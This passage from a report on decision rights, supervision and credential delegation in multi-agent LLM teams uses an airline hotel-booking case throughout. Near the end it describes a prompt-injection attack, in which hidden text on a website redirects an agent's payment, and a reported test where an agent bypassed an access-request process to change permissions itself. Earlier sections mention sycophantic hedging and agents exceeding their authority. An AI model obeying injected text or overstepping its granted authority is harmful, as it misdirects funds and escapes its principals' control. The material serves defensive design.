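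In the soccer example, the goalkeeper has permission to start a planned attack. Once he does, players in other roles must take on their missions. The right to start a plan is therefore separate from general authority over the players, which belongs to the coach and the team leader. Either of them can overrule a player, and the coach can also overrule the leader, who is one of the players. But a team may have two coaches, and neither has authority over the other. MOISE+ can rank missions, which tells a player who could take on two of them which comes first, but this ranking doesn't settle conflicts between the coaches.

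The model sets a minimum number of agents for a role or mission. If the only team leader leaves, the team no longer meets its specification, which makes the gap easy to detect. The role then stays empty until another agent accepts it. Hübner and colleagues leave open whether agents will follow the rules. A software platform now enforces these rules, according to the project website for Moise, the wider framework.

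The airline could use MOISE+ to require a check before every payment and to limit the lead agent's permission to the evening of the cancellation. It would still have to specify what the check involves. Otherwise, a checking agent would meet its obligation just by confirming that the hotel has 120 rooms free on the requested date, even if the date is wrong.

### Bidding for tasks

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how agents can allocate tasks by bidding. One agent, the manager, announces a task, the abilities it requires and a deadline. Other agents decide whether to bid, and the manager chooses one of the bidders as the contractor. The contractor can divide the task and invite bids for the parts, so an agent may be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

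The manager decides which agent gets the work, and that agent, the contractor, decides how to do it. The manager also uses its own selection rule to choose between equally good bids, and it can cancel the contract. If the contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again, but if the manager fails, the contractor may finish the work and have nobody to deliver it to.

Bidding helps the manager find a suitable agent because each bid contains information the manager lacked, but it does not test whether the task makes sense. If the lead agent had invited several hotel agents to bid and given them the wrong date, it would have picked the best offer for the wrong night.

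### Voting

Voting gives each member equal formal authority, regardless of how much it knows. Li and colleagues built a voting team to compare with AutoSwarm. Its members held three rounds of discussion, then voted on the final answer, which one of them submitted. A majority can overrule any member, but only someone outside the vote, such as the principal, can overrule the majority. An even number of voters can tie, so the team needs a casting vote or a default outcome. When the vote is on whether to make a payment, the safer default is usually not to pay. If a member leaves, the rest can carry on as long as enough remain for a valid vote.

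Mirsky and colleagues warn that a majority vote can produce an answer without showing what evidence supports it or why the opposing claims lost. In the hotel team, three of the four agents had no flight details and no reason to doubt the date. They would probably have voted with the lead agent, and a unanimous vote would have made the booking look safer than it was.

### Roles that agents choose for themselves

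Agents can also choose their own roles, as Claude Code teammates do when they pick tasks from a shared list. This helps if each agent knows its own abilities better than anyone else. But two agents may want the same role, and a necessary role may go unclaimed. A simple way to settle ties is to give the role to the first agent that claims it. Removing an unsuitable agent requires someone with authority over the whole team, and when an agent leaves, its role stays empty until another agent takes it.

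In MOISE+, agents decide whether to accept a role, but the specification caps how many agents can hold it. An agent also can't hold two roles at once unless the specification explicitly allows the combination. This could prevent the hotel agent from making itself the approver of its own bookings.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Stone and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, asked how to build an agent that works well with unfamiliar teammates without any prior agreement. They proposed testing such an agent by swapping it in for one member of many different teams and measuring how well those teams perform. To do well, the agent has to work out what its teammates can do and adapt to them. Mirsky and colleagues cite later work on what such an agent should ask its teammates, and when.

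This research addresses a real difficulty for agents from different companies, but it leaves out who is entitled to decide. The test measures the team's performance, so it doesn't show whether an agent had the authority to act as it did. A hotel agent that corrected the wrong date without asking would score well, even though it had exceeded its authority.

### A table of decision rights for the hotel-booking team

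A team can use different schemes for different decisions. The airline could let its lead agent direct the work and invite bids from hotel agents, but use fixed roles for approvals. The table shows one possible division, in which the checking agent can read the airline's flight records directly.

| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Carries out | Checks | May stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night and number of rooms | Lead agent | Checking agent, using the flight records | Lead agent | Duty manager, when asked to approve a payment | Checking agent, duty manager |
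| Booking refundable rooms | Hotel agent | Lead agent, up to a price limit | Hotel agent | Checking agent | Lead agent, checking agent, duty manager |
| Making a non-refundable payment | Lead agent | Duty manager | Payment agent | Checking agent, before the transfer | Checking agent, payment agent, duty manager |
| Replacing the lead agent | Any member that notices a failure | Duty manager | The airline's software | Checking agent, by comparing the new lead's plan with existing bookings | Duty manager |

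Only non-refundable payments and the replacement of the lead agent need the duty manager's approval. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that referring a decision to someone achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to judge it. The payment request should therefore show the manager the dates of the cancelled flight and the booking side by side, along with the price and the cancellation terms. Without these details, she would have only formal authority. If a storm cancels 30 flights in one night, she may not have time to read the details, and the airline will need more managers or more refundable rooms.

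Several agents are allowed to stop a payment because a short delay usually costs less than €18,000 in wasted rooms. But the hotel may sell the rooms to someone else during the delay, so the agents should only be able to pause a payment, leaving the duty manager to cancel or resume it. If she does not answer within, say, ten minutes, the request should go to her deputy rather than be treated as approved.

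With these rights, both the checking agent and the duty manager would have had to miss the wrong date, even though each had the correct one available. But the airline can't introduce the whole arrangement alone. The bank has to agree that its payment agent will wait for the duty manager, and the hotel agent's company has to agree to hold the rooms meanwhile.

### If the lead agent crashes halfway

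Suppose the lead agent crashes at 19:15, after the hotel agent has reserved refundable rooms but before anyone has paid for the final booking. Under command by a lead agent, none of the remaining agents can make decisions. Under the Contract Net Protocol, the hotel agent would finish its task but have no lead agent to report to. The three remaining agents could elect a new lead, but winning the vote would not entitle it to spend the airline's money. If agents choose their own roles, the hotel agent might take over and approve its own proposals.

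The table gives the choice to the duty manager. Until she appoints a new lead, the agents can keep the reservations but may not make new commitments. As in incident command, the new lead needs a briefing before it takes over, because if it didn't know about the reservations, it could request 120 more rooms. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software track responsibilities and unfinished commitments alongside the task's progress, so that a failure leads to proper coordination rather than just another model call. The airline has to store this information outside the lead agent, or it could be lost when that agent crashes.

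It can also be hard to tell from outside whether an agent has crashed or is just slow. If the old lead recovers at 19:25, the team may have two leads, each with apparently valid instructions. The duty manager therefore has to end the old lead's authority when appointing the new one, and the other agents need to know which lead to obey.

### If two principals give conflicting orders

Suppose 40 of the 120 passengers are customers of a partner airline, which pays for their rooms. The duty manager wants the €150 rooms near the airport, but the partner's manager orders cheaper rooms in the city. Aghion and Tirole note that shared authority makes no difference if the principals want the same thing. If they disagree, one of them is more likely to veto the decision, or the agent may play them off against each other. Even without intending to, the lead agent could settle a dispute that nobody gave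 it authority to settle, simply by following the latest order.

The easiest solution is to divide the decision, so that each airline chooses the rooms for its own passengers and the lead agent makes two bookings. This doesn't work if the only suitable hotel offers all 120 rooms as a single block. A vote between two principals would end in a tie, and no higher authority exists to break it. The airlines could agree in advance, and specify in MOISE+, that finding beds for the night takes priority over saving money. This would settle the matter if the city had too few rooms, but not if both hotels could take everyone.

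For that situation, the airlines need to agree before the evening begins on who decides about shared purchases and how much the other airline must pay. They might let the airline that cancelled the flight decide, and cap its partner's share at €100 per room. Without an agreement, the lead agent should reserve refundable rooms if it can, and ask both managers to settle the dispute before the free cancellation period ends.

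## What experiments show about lead agents, peers and self-chosen roles

The arguments so far for a lead agent, a vote or self-chosen roles rest on economic theory, older software research and reasoning about the hotel team. Since 2025, several research groups have compared these structures by giving the same tasks to differently organised teams of language-model agents. Their results conflict, because supervised teams did much better in some experiments and teams of equals did better in others. One explanation is that a supervisor helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion.

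### A manager that can order revisions

Most comparisons change several things about a team at once, so it is hard to tell whether authority made the difference. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tried to isolate the effect of authority in a Leiden University study, *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. Their agents wrote business reports about gaming laptops, using Amazon product listings and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, all working from a shared record.

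In one version of the team, the manager could reject an agent's work and order revisions, up to twice per report. In the other, the manager could only comment, and the work passed once from the researcher through to the critic. Both versions wrote a report on each of 43 laptops. Models from five developers were assigned to the roles at random, with the same assignment for both reports on a laptop.

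The five models then graded every report on a scale from 1 to 5. Teams whose manager could not force revisions scored about 0.09 points higher on both utility and clarity. Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by how much it varied from laptop to laptop, was 0.42 for utility and 0.34 for clarity. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

Utility was the average of three grades, and only "strategic depth" differed by a statistically significant amount. This grade measured how well a report connected a laptop's flaws to consequences for the business, and it accounted for just under half of the utility gap. The clarity gap came entirely from conciseness. The reports were equally long, at a little over 1,000 words, but those from teams with a powerful manager contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". These teams also took 34% longer and used 51.5%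 more tokens, the small units of text by which companies usually charge for using a model.

On plain facts there was nothing for a manager to improve. Of the 86 reports, 85 restated every specification in the product listing correctly.

### Tracing the gap to revision

The manager used its power in 32 of the 43 runs. Agachan and colleagues recovered every draft from the logs and counted the hedges. First drafts in these teams had 3.6 hedges per 1,000 words, not significantly different from the 3.3 in the other teams' reports. In the 31 runs where the writer wrote a second draft, the rate rose from 3.5 to 5.4, so the extra hedging appeared only after the manager intervened.

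The revisions were also shallow. A typical second draft kept 88% of the first draft's wording, and none was a substantial rewrite. The writer left the analysis as it was, softened its claims and added qualifications. Agachan and colleagues see this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to go along with whoever corrects them. There was no penalty for ignoring the order, so the threat of one can't explain why the writer complied.

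The drafts show where the hedging came from, but they are weaker evidence about the lower grades because the judges graded only finished reports. Agachan and colleagues use a correlation to connect revision with quality. Among the teams with a powerful manager, clarity fell by 0.14 points for each revision the manager ordered. But the manager chose which work to send back, so weak drafts may have led it to order more revisions. The figure also halves if three runs are excluded in which the manager asked for a third revision and the software refused. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its power, the reports scored slightly higher than their counterparts, though with so few pairs this could be chance.

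A larger gap in the argument is that the writer in the other teams never revised. The experiment therefore compares ordered revision with no revision. A writer that freely accepted a colleague's suggestion might hedge just as much. The managers also differed in what they read, as well as in their power. The one that could order revisions read the whole shared record, while the other read only the latest contribution. Agachan and colleagues propose follow-up experiments in which peers negotiate changes without authority, or in which a failed fact check triggers the revision. These would help separate the effect of an order from the effect of rewriting.

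The grades are also uncertain. The five models that wrote the reports also judged them, and they often disagreed about a report's quality. The utility result holds whichever judge is left out, but the clarity result loses statistical significance if any one of three particular judges is left out. Two people also compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the report from the team without forced revisions in 21 of 39 choices overall, but one rater chose it 14 times out of 20 and the other 7 times out of 19.

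Hedging is also not always a fault. The experiment accepted laptops with as few as five customer reviews, and "may" can be the right word when the evidence is that thin. Nobody checked whether the firmer claims were true. The experiment also tested only one kind of report about one kind of product, with one set of instructions for the manager. It provides good evidence that these models hedge more after an order to revise, but modest evidence that the order made the reports worse.

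### A fixed order with self-chosen roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, took the opposite approach and compared many arrangements on a large scale. She reports more than 25,000 task runs, although her tables add up to about 20,800. Three of the arrangements matter most here:

- Under central coordination, one agent assigns roles to all the others, which then work at the same time.
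- Under the sequential arrangement, agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits the task out.
- Under full autonomy, all agents choose their roles at the same moment. They know which roles agents took in earlier tasks, but not what the others are doing now.

The sequential arrangement did best. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on planning tasks with several dependent stages, it scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than the 0.767 under central coordination. The advantage was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The comparison with full autonomy comes from a smaller pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, in which the sequential arrangement scored 0.724, 44% higher than the 0.503 under full autonomy.

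All these scores came from a language model, GPT-4o in the earlier experiments and GPT-5.4 in the later ones. It rated each solution from one to four on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the sum of those ratings divided by 16. No person graded any of the work, and the tasks were artificial. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer wordy answers and plans a study with human raters.

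Even if the scores are accurate, they don't show that a supervisor's authority is harmful. Dochkina's coordinator assigned roles but never reviewed the results, so the experiment did not test the power to reject work. The arrangements also gave agents different information. An agent in the sequence could see what earlier agents had finished and fill the gaps, while agents under central coordination worked in parallel from one agent's plan. Letting those agents see each other's work might have removed much of the difference in scores.

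The sequence also gives hidden authority to whichever agent goes first, because the others build on its work even if it has no right to command them. If the airline's lead agent went first and wrote the wrong date, the other three could choose their roles freely and still book rooms for the wrong night.

Dochkina also concludes that freedom suits only capable models, and that below some threshold of ability rigid structure is better. She bases this on a comparison of agents that organised themselves freely with agents in fixed roles, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better with freedom and GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and her other results complicate the claim. GLM-5 gained 12% when its agents chose their own roles in sequence, and the pilot that showed a large advantage for this arrangement used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Weaker models may need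 some structure, but in these tests a fixed order seems to provide enough.

### Results in favour of supervision

The clearest success for hierarchy comes from *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a system modelled on a company. Three "executives" were in charge of planning, other agents drafted and reviewed an answer, and a third layer settled the final wording and checked the format. Wang, Shen and colleagues compared this hierarchy with a flat team in which almost all the same agents discussed the question as equals.

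On SQuAD 2.0, a test of questions about a short text, the company structure raised the score of the model GPT-OSS-120B from 31 to 63 out of 100 and used 75% fewer tokens. On MuSiQue, where an answer combines facts from several paragraphs, the model's score rose from 48 to 58. The company scored higher with all three models on both tests. On MuSR, which asks for conclusions from long stories such as murder mysteries, the flat team scored higher with two of the three models. GPT-OSS-120B scored 69 in the flat team and 59.5 in the company.

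Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the text, and the right response is to decline. Flat teams declined at most 3% of these questions, while the company in its standard setting declined 19% to 37%, depending on the model. The company still answered most of them, but the difference is relevant to the hotel team, whose members completed a request they should have questioned.

Supervision may not have caused these gains. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, so the final layer could have raised it just by trimming answers to the expected form. Wang and colleagues also tested a stricter setting that allowed less interaction between agents. On SQuAD 2.0, it scored about the same as the standard setting with less than half as many tokens, so the extra discussion and review seem to have contributed little on that test. The "compliance officer" checks only the format,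 so it could not have caught a wrong answer.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. In the tasks, agents used tools over many steps. By the researchers' measure, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and the software only combined their results. With a central coordinator, the factor was 4.4. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the coordinator catching errors before they reach the final result.

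However, agents that never see one another's work are a weak baseline for judging a lead agent. A company would also want to know how well peers catch errors when they can read each other's results. The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 does not measure this, though Kim and colleagues also report that structures without central verification tend to spread errors more, which supports using a coordinator.

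Limiting the spread of errors also did not guarantee that a team would outperform a single agent. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, central coordination improved performance by 80.8%. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every type of team did at least 39% worse than one agent, and independent agents did 70% worse. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents usually hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model, which uses features of the task and the team, correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations. The airline should therefore first ask whether the booking needs a team. It probably does, because the payment and the rooms belong to other companies.

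### What happens among equals

In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), Muralidharan, Kwak and An compared flat teams, which discussed a problem and then voted, with hierarchies in which a leader gave instructions, read the answers and could overrule the majority. The flat teams were more accurate, by about 9.5 percentage points on questions of everyday knowledge and 6 points on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

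On two tests of social judgement, the difference was not statistically significant. The published figures for one of them are inconsistent. Flat teams lead by 7 to 14 points with every model in a table of accuracies, but by less than one point on average in the statistical test. All the agents ran on small models, far less capable than current ones. These results should therefore carry less weight than the direction of the two clear findings.

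The advantage may come from voting and not from discussion or equality. A 2025 study by Choi and colleagues found that voting accounts for nearly all the gains when agents debate and then vote. If several agents each have a fair chance of being right, a majority is often more reliable than one leader, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. Voting would not have helped the hotel team, for example, because its agents all had the same wrong date.

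Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, examined what voting teams do with a member who knows more than the rest. Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. The researchers measured how far a team fell short of its best member, as a share of that member's score:

(best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

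On five demanding tests of knowledge and reasoning, teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member could alone. A 25% gap, for example, would mean that the team solved 60 problems when its best member could solve 80. The teams included models from different developers, some much stronger than others.

Teams still fell short of their expert's performance when Pappu and colleagues told them who the expert was, using instructions tuned to encourage deference. In one exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one agent had the expert's information. The others tended to negotiate a compromise between its ranking and their own. Larger teams diluted expertise further. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite.

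When one agent had instructions to sabotage the team, performance hardly suffered, because the same tendency to compromise diluted its contribution. A team that defers more readily to its best member would presumably be easier for a confident but mistaken member to mislead.

These experiments suggest that a company should not rely on an expert agent to persuade the others. Suppose only the checking agent can read the flight records, and it tells the others that the date is wrong. In a discussion among equals, three agents with the wrong date could outvote it. If it has the authority to stop the booking, it doesn't need to convince them. That authority should cover only the date, because access to flight records doesn't make the agent an expert on hotels. The experiments do not show that a lead agent would use expertise better, because the teams had no leader by design.

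### Whether verifiability explains the results

Agachan and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results depend on whether the supervisor can verify the work. If a manager finds a wrong specification, the writer has a fact to correct. But calling a report insufficiently strategic is only an opinion, and a compliant writer responds by softening the text. Their experiment found harm where the manager had only an opinion. The reports were already almost perfect on the part the manager could verify, so evidence that authority helps with verifiable work has to come from other studies.

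"Verifiable" can also mean either that an answer key exists or that the supervisor has something better than its own judgement to check against. A key that only the researchers can see doesn't help the supervisor. In the study by Muralidharan and colleagues, flat teams did clearly better on questions with definite answers, while the social tasks showed no reliable difference. Agachan and colleagues place this study among those with open-ended and social tasks, which would make the flat teams' success easy to explain. The results contradict that explanation if "verifiable" means that a key exists, but they fit it under the second meaning, because the leaders apparently had only their own judgement to rely on.

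The table applies this stricter meaning to the main results.

| Experiment | What the supervisor could check against | How the supervised team did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reports: quality of the analysis | Mostly its own judgement | Slightly worse than the flat team | Yes |
| Laptop reports: specifications | The product listing | As well as the flat team, with almost no errors | No test, because there was nothing to correct |
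| Everyday knowledge and reasoning questions | Its own judgement | Worse than the flat team | Yes |
| Questions about short texts | The text itself | Better than the flat team | Yes, but the final layer may explain part of the gain |
| Conclusions from long stories | The story, after much of the same reasoning | Worse than the flat team with two of three models | Unclear |
| Planning game | Whether each step is possible | Worse than a single agent | No |
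| Sequential order against central coordination | Nothing, because the coordinator did not review | Worse than the sequential team | No test |

The planning game is the clearest exception. A plan can be checked against the game's rules, yet the teams did poorly even with central coordination. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of splitting one chain of reasoning among several agents with a limited budget. Whether a supervisor improves a team may still depend on whether the work can be checked, but being able to check the work doesn't make a team worthwhile for a task that suits one agent better.

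The long stories are a different problem because it is debatable whether a murder mystery is hard to verify. A supporter of the explanation could argue that the reviewer has to solve the mystery again, and a critic could reply that the reviewer had the whole story to work from. If researchers decide which tasks count as verifiable only after seeing who won, the explanation can fit almost any result. Before the team starts, they need to measure how well the supervisor can tell good work from bad.

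A simple calculation shows what to measure. Suppose a draft is either right or wrong, and is right with probability c. The supervisor rejects a wrong draft with probability h and a right one with probability f. After a rejection, the worker repairs a wrong draft with probability g and spoils a right one with probability s. The supervisor then changes the share of right results by

(1 − c)hg − cfs.

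A supervisor's net effect is the gain from repaired errors minus the loss from spoiled good work. Suppose a worker's drafts are right 80% of the time, and when told to revise, it fixes half of its wrong drafts and spoils half of its right ones. A supervisor with reliable records might reject 90% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones, which would raise the share of right results by 7 percentage points. A supervisor with only an opinion might reject 50% of wrong drafts and 40% of right ones, which would lower the share by 11 points. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure them by giving a supervisor a mixture of correct and deliberately faulty drafts.

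The formula also shows why compliance matters. A worker that gives in when it is right has a high s, so even a fairly good supervisor can make the results worse. A worker that can answer a rejection with evidence, and keep its draft if the evidence holds, would have a lower s. A better worker also leaves the supervisor fewer wrong drafts to fix and more correct ones to spoil. This may partly explain why extra agents stopped helping once a single agent did well in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, who emphasise the overhead of coordination.

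Supervision may not be the main difficulty. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways agent teams fail. According to Agachan and colleagues, that study traced most breakdowns to poor specifications and misalignment between agents rather than to a lack of supervision. The hotel booking failed because of a poor specification, since the mistake was in the request.

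For now, the explanation is a reasonable basis for designing a team, though no experiment has tested it by changing only what a supervisor can verify. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a failed check, not a manager's impression of quality, should trigger a revision. In the hotel team, a date that differs from the flight records would count as a failed check. If the lead agent thinks another hotel would be nicer, it should say so without ordering a new search.

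### What the experiments leave unmeasured

None of these experiments tested the right to stop an action, which matters most for the hotel payment. The finding that forced revisions can harm a report is no argument against letting an agent hold a payment, because a revision changes the work while a pause leaves the booking as it is. Average quality is also a poor guide to rare, expensive mistakes, so a structure that produces slightly better reports may still be the wrong choice if it lets through one more €18,000 error a year.

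The studies did not measure accountability either. Muralidharan and colleagues came closest by questioning their agents before and after each task, and the agents rated their teams lower afterwards. But the researchers asked these questions to study the teams, and the answers had no consequences for the agents or the companies behind them. The extra hedging in the Leiden reports could make accountability harder even if it did not lower their quality. If a hotel agent writes that rooms "may be available" for the right night, it is harder to establish later whether the agent made a mistake.

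In each experiment, all the agents worked for the same group of researchers. Quality was much lower on Dochkina's hardest tasks than on the others. Some of these tasks described a conflict over resources between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance director, but the agents only had to propose a solution. None of them represented one side, as a partner airline's agent would. The saboteur in the experiments by Pappu and colleagues worked against its team, but it had no legitimate interest that the others needed to respect.

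The experiments didn't test teams of strangers like the one in the hotel case. Several teams combined models from different developers, but the researchers wrote all the instructions, ran the agents on common software and let them read much of each other's work. Agents that meet through A2A don't have this access. A bank is unlikely to show a hotel company everything its payment agent has done, so the airline may not be able to use the arrangement that did best in Dochkina's experiments, in which each agent reads all the work finished before it starts its own.

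## How permissions are granted, passed on and withdrawn

The bank's software has no access to the airline's plans or the other agents' reasoning, so it has to determine from the payment request whether the airline allowed the payment. The airline's mandate therefore has to be expressed as a credential, which is data that an agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do. A common kind is the token, a short digital message that the issuer signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and any change to the message makes the signature invalid.

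### What a credential can express

Suppose the airline authorizes its lead agent to spend €20,000 on hotel rooms until 20:00. The table shows what the bank could check if a token contained every part of this mandate.

| Part of the mandate | In the lead agent's token | What the bank's software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it | The airline | Whether the signature matches the airline's public key |
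| Who holds it | The lead agent | Whether the agent has the secret key that belongs to the token |
| Purpose | Rooms for passengers of the cancelled flight | Whether the payee is a hotel, but not whether the rooms suit these passengers |
| Limit | €20,000 in total | The amount, if the bank also knows what the agent has already spent |
| Expiry | 20:00 | The time on its own clock |
| Passing on | Allowed, within narrower limits | Whether each later limit is at least as strict |

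The purpose is the hardest part to check. Bucci and Lu point out that a human delegate can ask what the principal meant, while software acts on the rules it has. They add that conditions are often partly lost when authority passes between systems. If the hotel agent's software has no field for the purpose, the bank may receive a permission to pay for hotels that doesn't mention the flight.

Many agents use credentials that express even less. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns about API keys, which work like fixed passwords for software. They usually give broad access and don't prove who is using them, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An ordinary token can be more specific, but a thief who copies it can still use it. NIST recommends tying the token to a secret key that the agent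 must prove it has, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

Holding a valid token also doesn't keep an agent within its authority, so the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Translating Promise into Value* favours checking authority at every action instead of relying on the token's expiry. Bucci and Lu also want software to refuse any action it can't verify, even during a network failure. This is the right default for payments, but the airline would need another way to pay for rooms if the bank's checks failed on the night of a storm.

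### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth, the most widely used standard for granting access, is behind the "Allow" buttons that let one application use a person's account in another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of consent the main way for people to give authority to agents that use consumer services. But a developer of agent software, writing for O'Reilly, objects that OAuth suits a single application and not a chain of agents. If the first agent passes work to a second, the second either reuses the original access token, which gives it too much authority, or has no token, which leaves its actions untraceable.

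An extension called OAuth Token Exchange lets the second agent obtain a token of its own. In the hotel case, it could work as follows:

1. The airline's authorization server, the program that issues its tokens, gives the lead agent a token for €20,000 that expires at 20:00.
2. The hotel agent asks the server for a token. Its request includes the lead agent's token, to show whose authority it wants to use, and its own, to show who it is.
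3. The server checks both tokens against the airline's rules and issues a new one for €18,000. This token identifies the hotel agent and the party it acts for.
4. The hotel agent presents the new token with its payment request, so the bank can tell its actions from the lead agent's.

In step 2, the hotel agent receives a copy of the lead agent's token. If that token works for anyone who has it, the hotel agent could spend the full €20,000, so the token should work only with the lead agent's secret key.

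The server is also responsible for making the new limit narrower. According to *Delegation Without Escalation*, the standard doesn't enforce this by default, and an attacker may be able to submit two tokens that don't belong together. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token cover one specific action, such as paying one hotel for 120 rooms, instead of payments in general. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for carrying the terms of a permission along a chain of agents.

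### Tokens that each holder can narrow

Capability tokens let an agent pass on authority without asking a central server. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* compares them to a shared link to an online document, whose owner decides in advance whether anyone with the link may view, comment or edit. Each holder can pass the token on with less authority, even to an agent that nobody knew about when the token was issued.

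In a typical design, the airline signs a token for the lead agent. The lead agent adds and signs a line that names the hotel agent and sets a limit of €18,000. The hotel agent adds and signs a line for the payment agent, with a limit of €150 a room. The bank checks every signature and applies every limit. If the hotel agent had written €50,000, the earlier limits would still apply. Attenuation is therefore part of the mechanism and doesn't depend on a server applying the right rule.

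The disadvantage is that the airline may not find out who holds its authority. It could forbid agents to pass permissions on, but Alan Karp, a computer scientist who has promoted capability systems for decades, rejects this approach in his article for the foundation, *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*. One reason to agree with him is that an agent that needs help but can't issue a narrower permission may share its own credential instead. The helper then has all of the agent's authority, and the records no longer show which of them acted.

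An agent can also have permission to arrange payments without having access to the money. The O'Reilly article describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent to arrange a payment, which a banking agent then makes. Only the banking agent needs access to the account. Similarly, the hotel agent's €18,000 should be a limit on the payments it may request, not money it can move.

### The limits applied to the wrong booking

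Suppose the payment request for the wrong night arrives at 19:40.

| Limit | What the request contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent: €20,000 until 20:00 | €18,000 at 19:40 | Within the limit |
| Hotel agent: €18,000 | €18,000 | Exactly at the limit |
| Payment agent: €150 a room | 120 rooms at €150 | Exactly at the limit |
| Night of the stay: no limit set | The wrong night | No check |

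The payment complies with every permission in the chain, although the passengers will have nowhere to sleep. The limits still help, because if the lead agent had also asked for 1,200 rooms by mistake, the bank would have refused to pay €180,000. But they can't prevent the actual loss, because the correct booking costs the same €18,000 and any limit low enough to stop the wrong booking would have blocked it too.

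The bank needs to check each payment against every limit in the chain, not just the last one. The payment agent's limit is €150 a room with no maximum number of rooms, so that limit alone would allow 134 rooms for €20,100. The hotel agent's limit allows only 120 rooms.

A permission could prevent this particular mistake if it included the date. The airline's booking system could copy the date from the flight records into the mandate, and the bank would then refuse to pay for another night. If the lead agent filled in the date instead, the signed mandate would contain the same error.

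But the airline can't write such a condition for everything it intends. The next mistake might concern the city or the number of beds. Stricter conditions can also block reasonable decisions, such as booking a second night when the replacement flight leaves two days later. Bucci and Lu add that agents built on language models decide how to approach a task while doing it, so nobody can fully predict which permissions they will need.

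### Two agents with one budget

Attenuation limits each permission only by the one it came from, so it doesn't limit what several agents spend in total. Suppose no hotel has 120 free rooms, so the lead agent recruits two hotel agents and gives each a limit of €18,000. Both permissions are valid because each limit is below €20,000, but together the two agents could spend €36,000.

The lead agent could split the budget and give each of the two booking agents €10,000. This keeps the total within the limit without further coordination, but it can block a good booking. If one agent finds 100 rooms for €15,000 and the other finds 20 for €3,000, the airline can afford all of them, but the first agent is only permitted to book 66.

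The bank could instead count all spending under the lead agent's original token. If S is the amount already spent or reserved and a is the new payment, the bank accepts the payment only if

S + a ≤ €20,000.

Each agent's own limit still applies. The bank has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests for €12,000 arrive together, the bank could check each against the same available €20,000 and approve both, for a total of €24,000. If a payment fails, the bank releases the reserved amount.

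Retries need similar care because the payment agent may resend a request for an €18,000 payment if the confirmation gets lost. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a system for access requests that accepts each authorized request once and answers an identical retry with the original tracking number. A bank that worked this way would return the first receipt instead of paying twice.

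A joint count requires a record of every payment in one place. If the hotel agents use different banks, neither bank has a record of what the other has paid, so the airline must keep the count itself or split the budget. The count should also include rooms. Two agents that each try to book 120 rooms could together book 133 for €19,950, which is within the budget but 13 rooms too many.

### The confused deputy problem

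A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its valid authority. The Biometric Update article gives the example of Emily, an employee who asks her company's AI assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, a persuasive user or a document with hidden instructions can get it to change permissions it shouldn't. The log records only that the administrator account made the change, not who wanted it.

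The article also describes a real test in which nobody tried to manipulate the agent. The agent was supposed to file requests for access, but when a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, it tried to change the permissions directly.

In the hotel case, a fraudster could hide text on a hotel's website telling booking agents to send payments to another account. An agent that treats text it has found as an instruction has fallen for what is called prompt injection. The hotel agent copies the account number into its payment request. The hotel agent's token is genuine and the amount is within every limit, so the payment agent sends the airline's money to the fraudster. If the permission listed the approved hotel accounts, the bank would refuse this payment. But it would still allow payment for an unnecessarily expensive room at an approved hotel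 if the price was within the limit.

The wrong date is not a confused deputy problem in the strict sense, because no one misled the agents on purpose. The bank misses both errors because an access check only compares a request with a permission. For example, the bank could receive the same request for rooms on 14 March, with the same permissions, whether the airline has cancelled a flight on that date or has cancelled one on 13 March and the lead agent has made a mistake. A check that uses only the request and the permissions must give the same answer in both cases. To tell them apart, the bank would also need the flight records.

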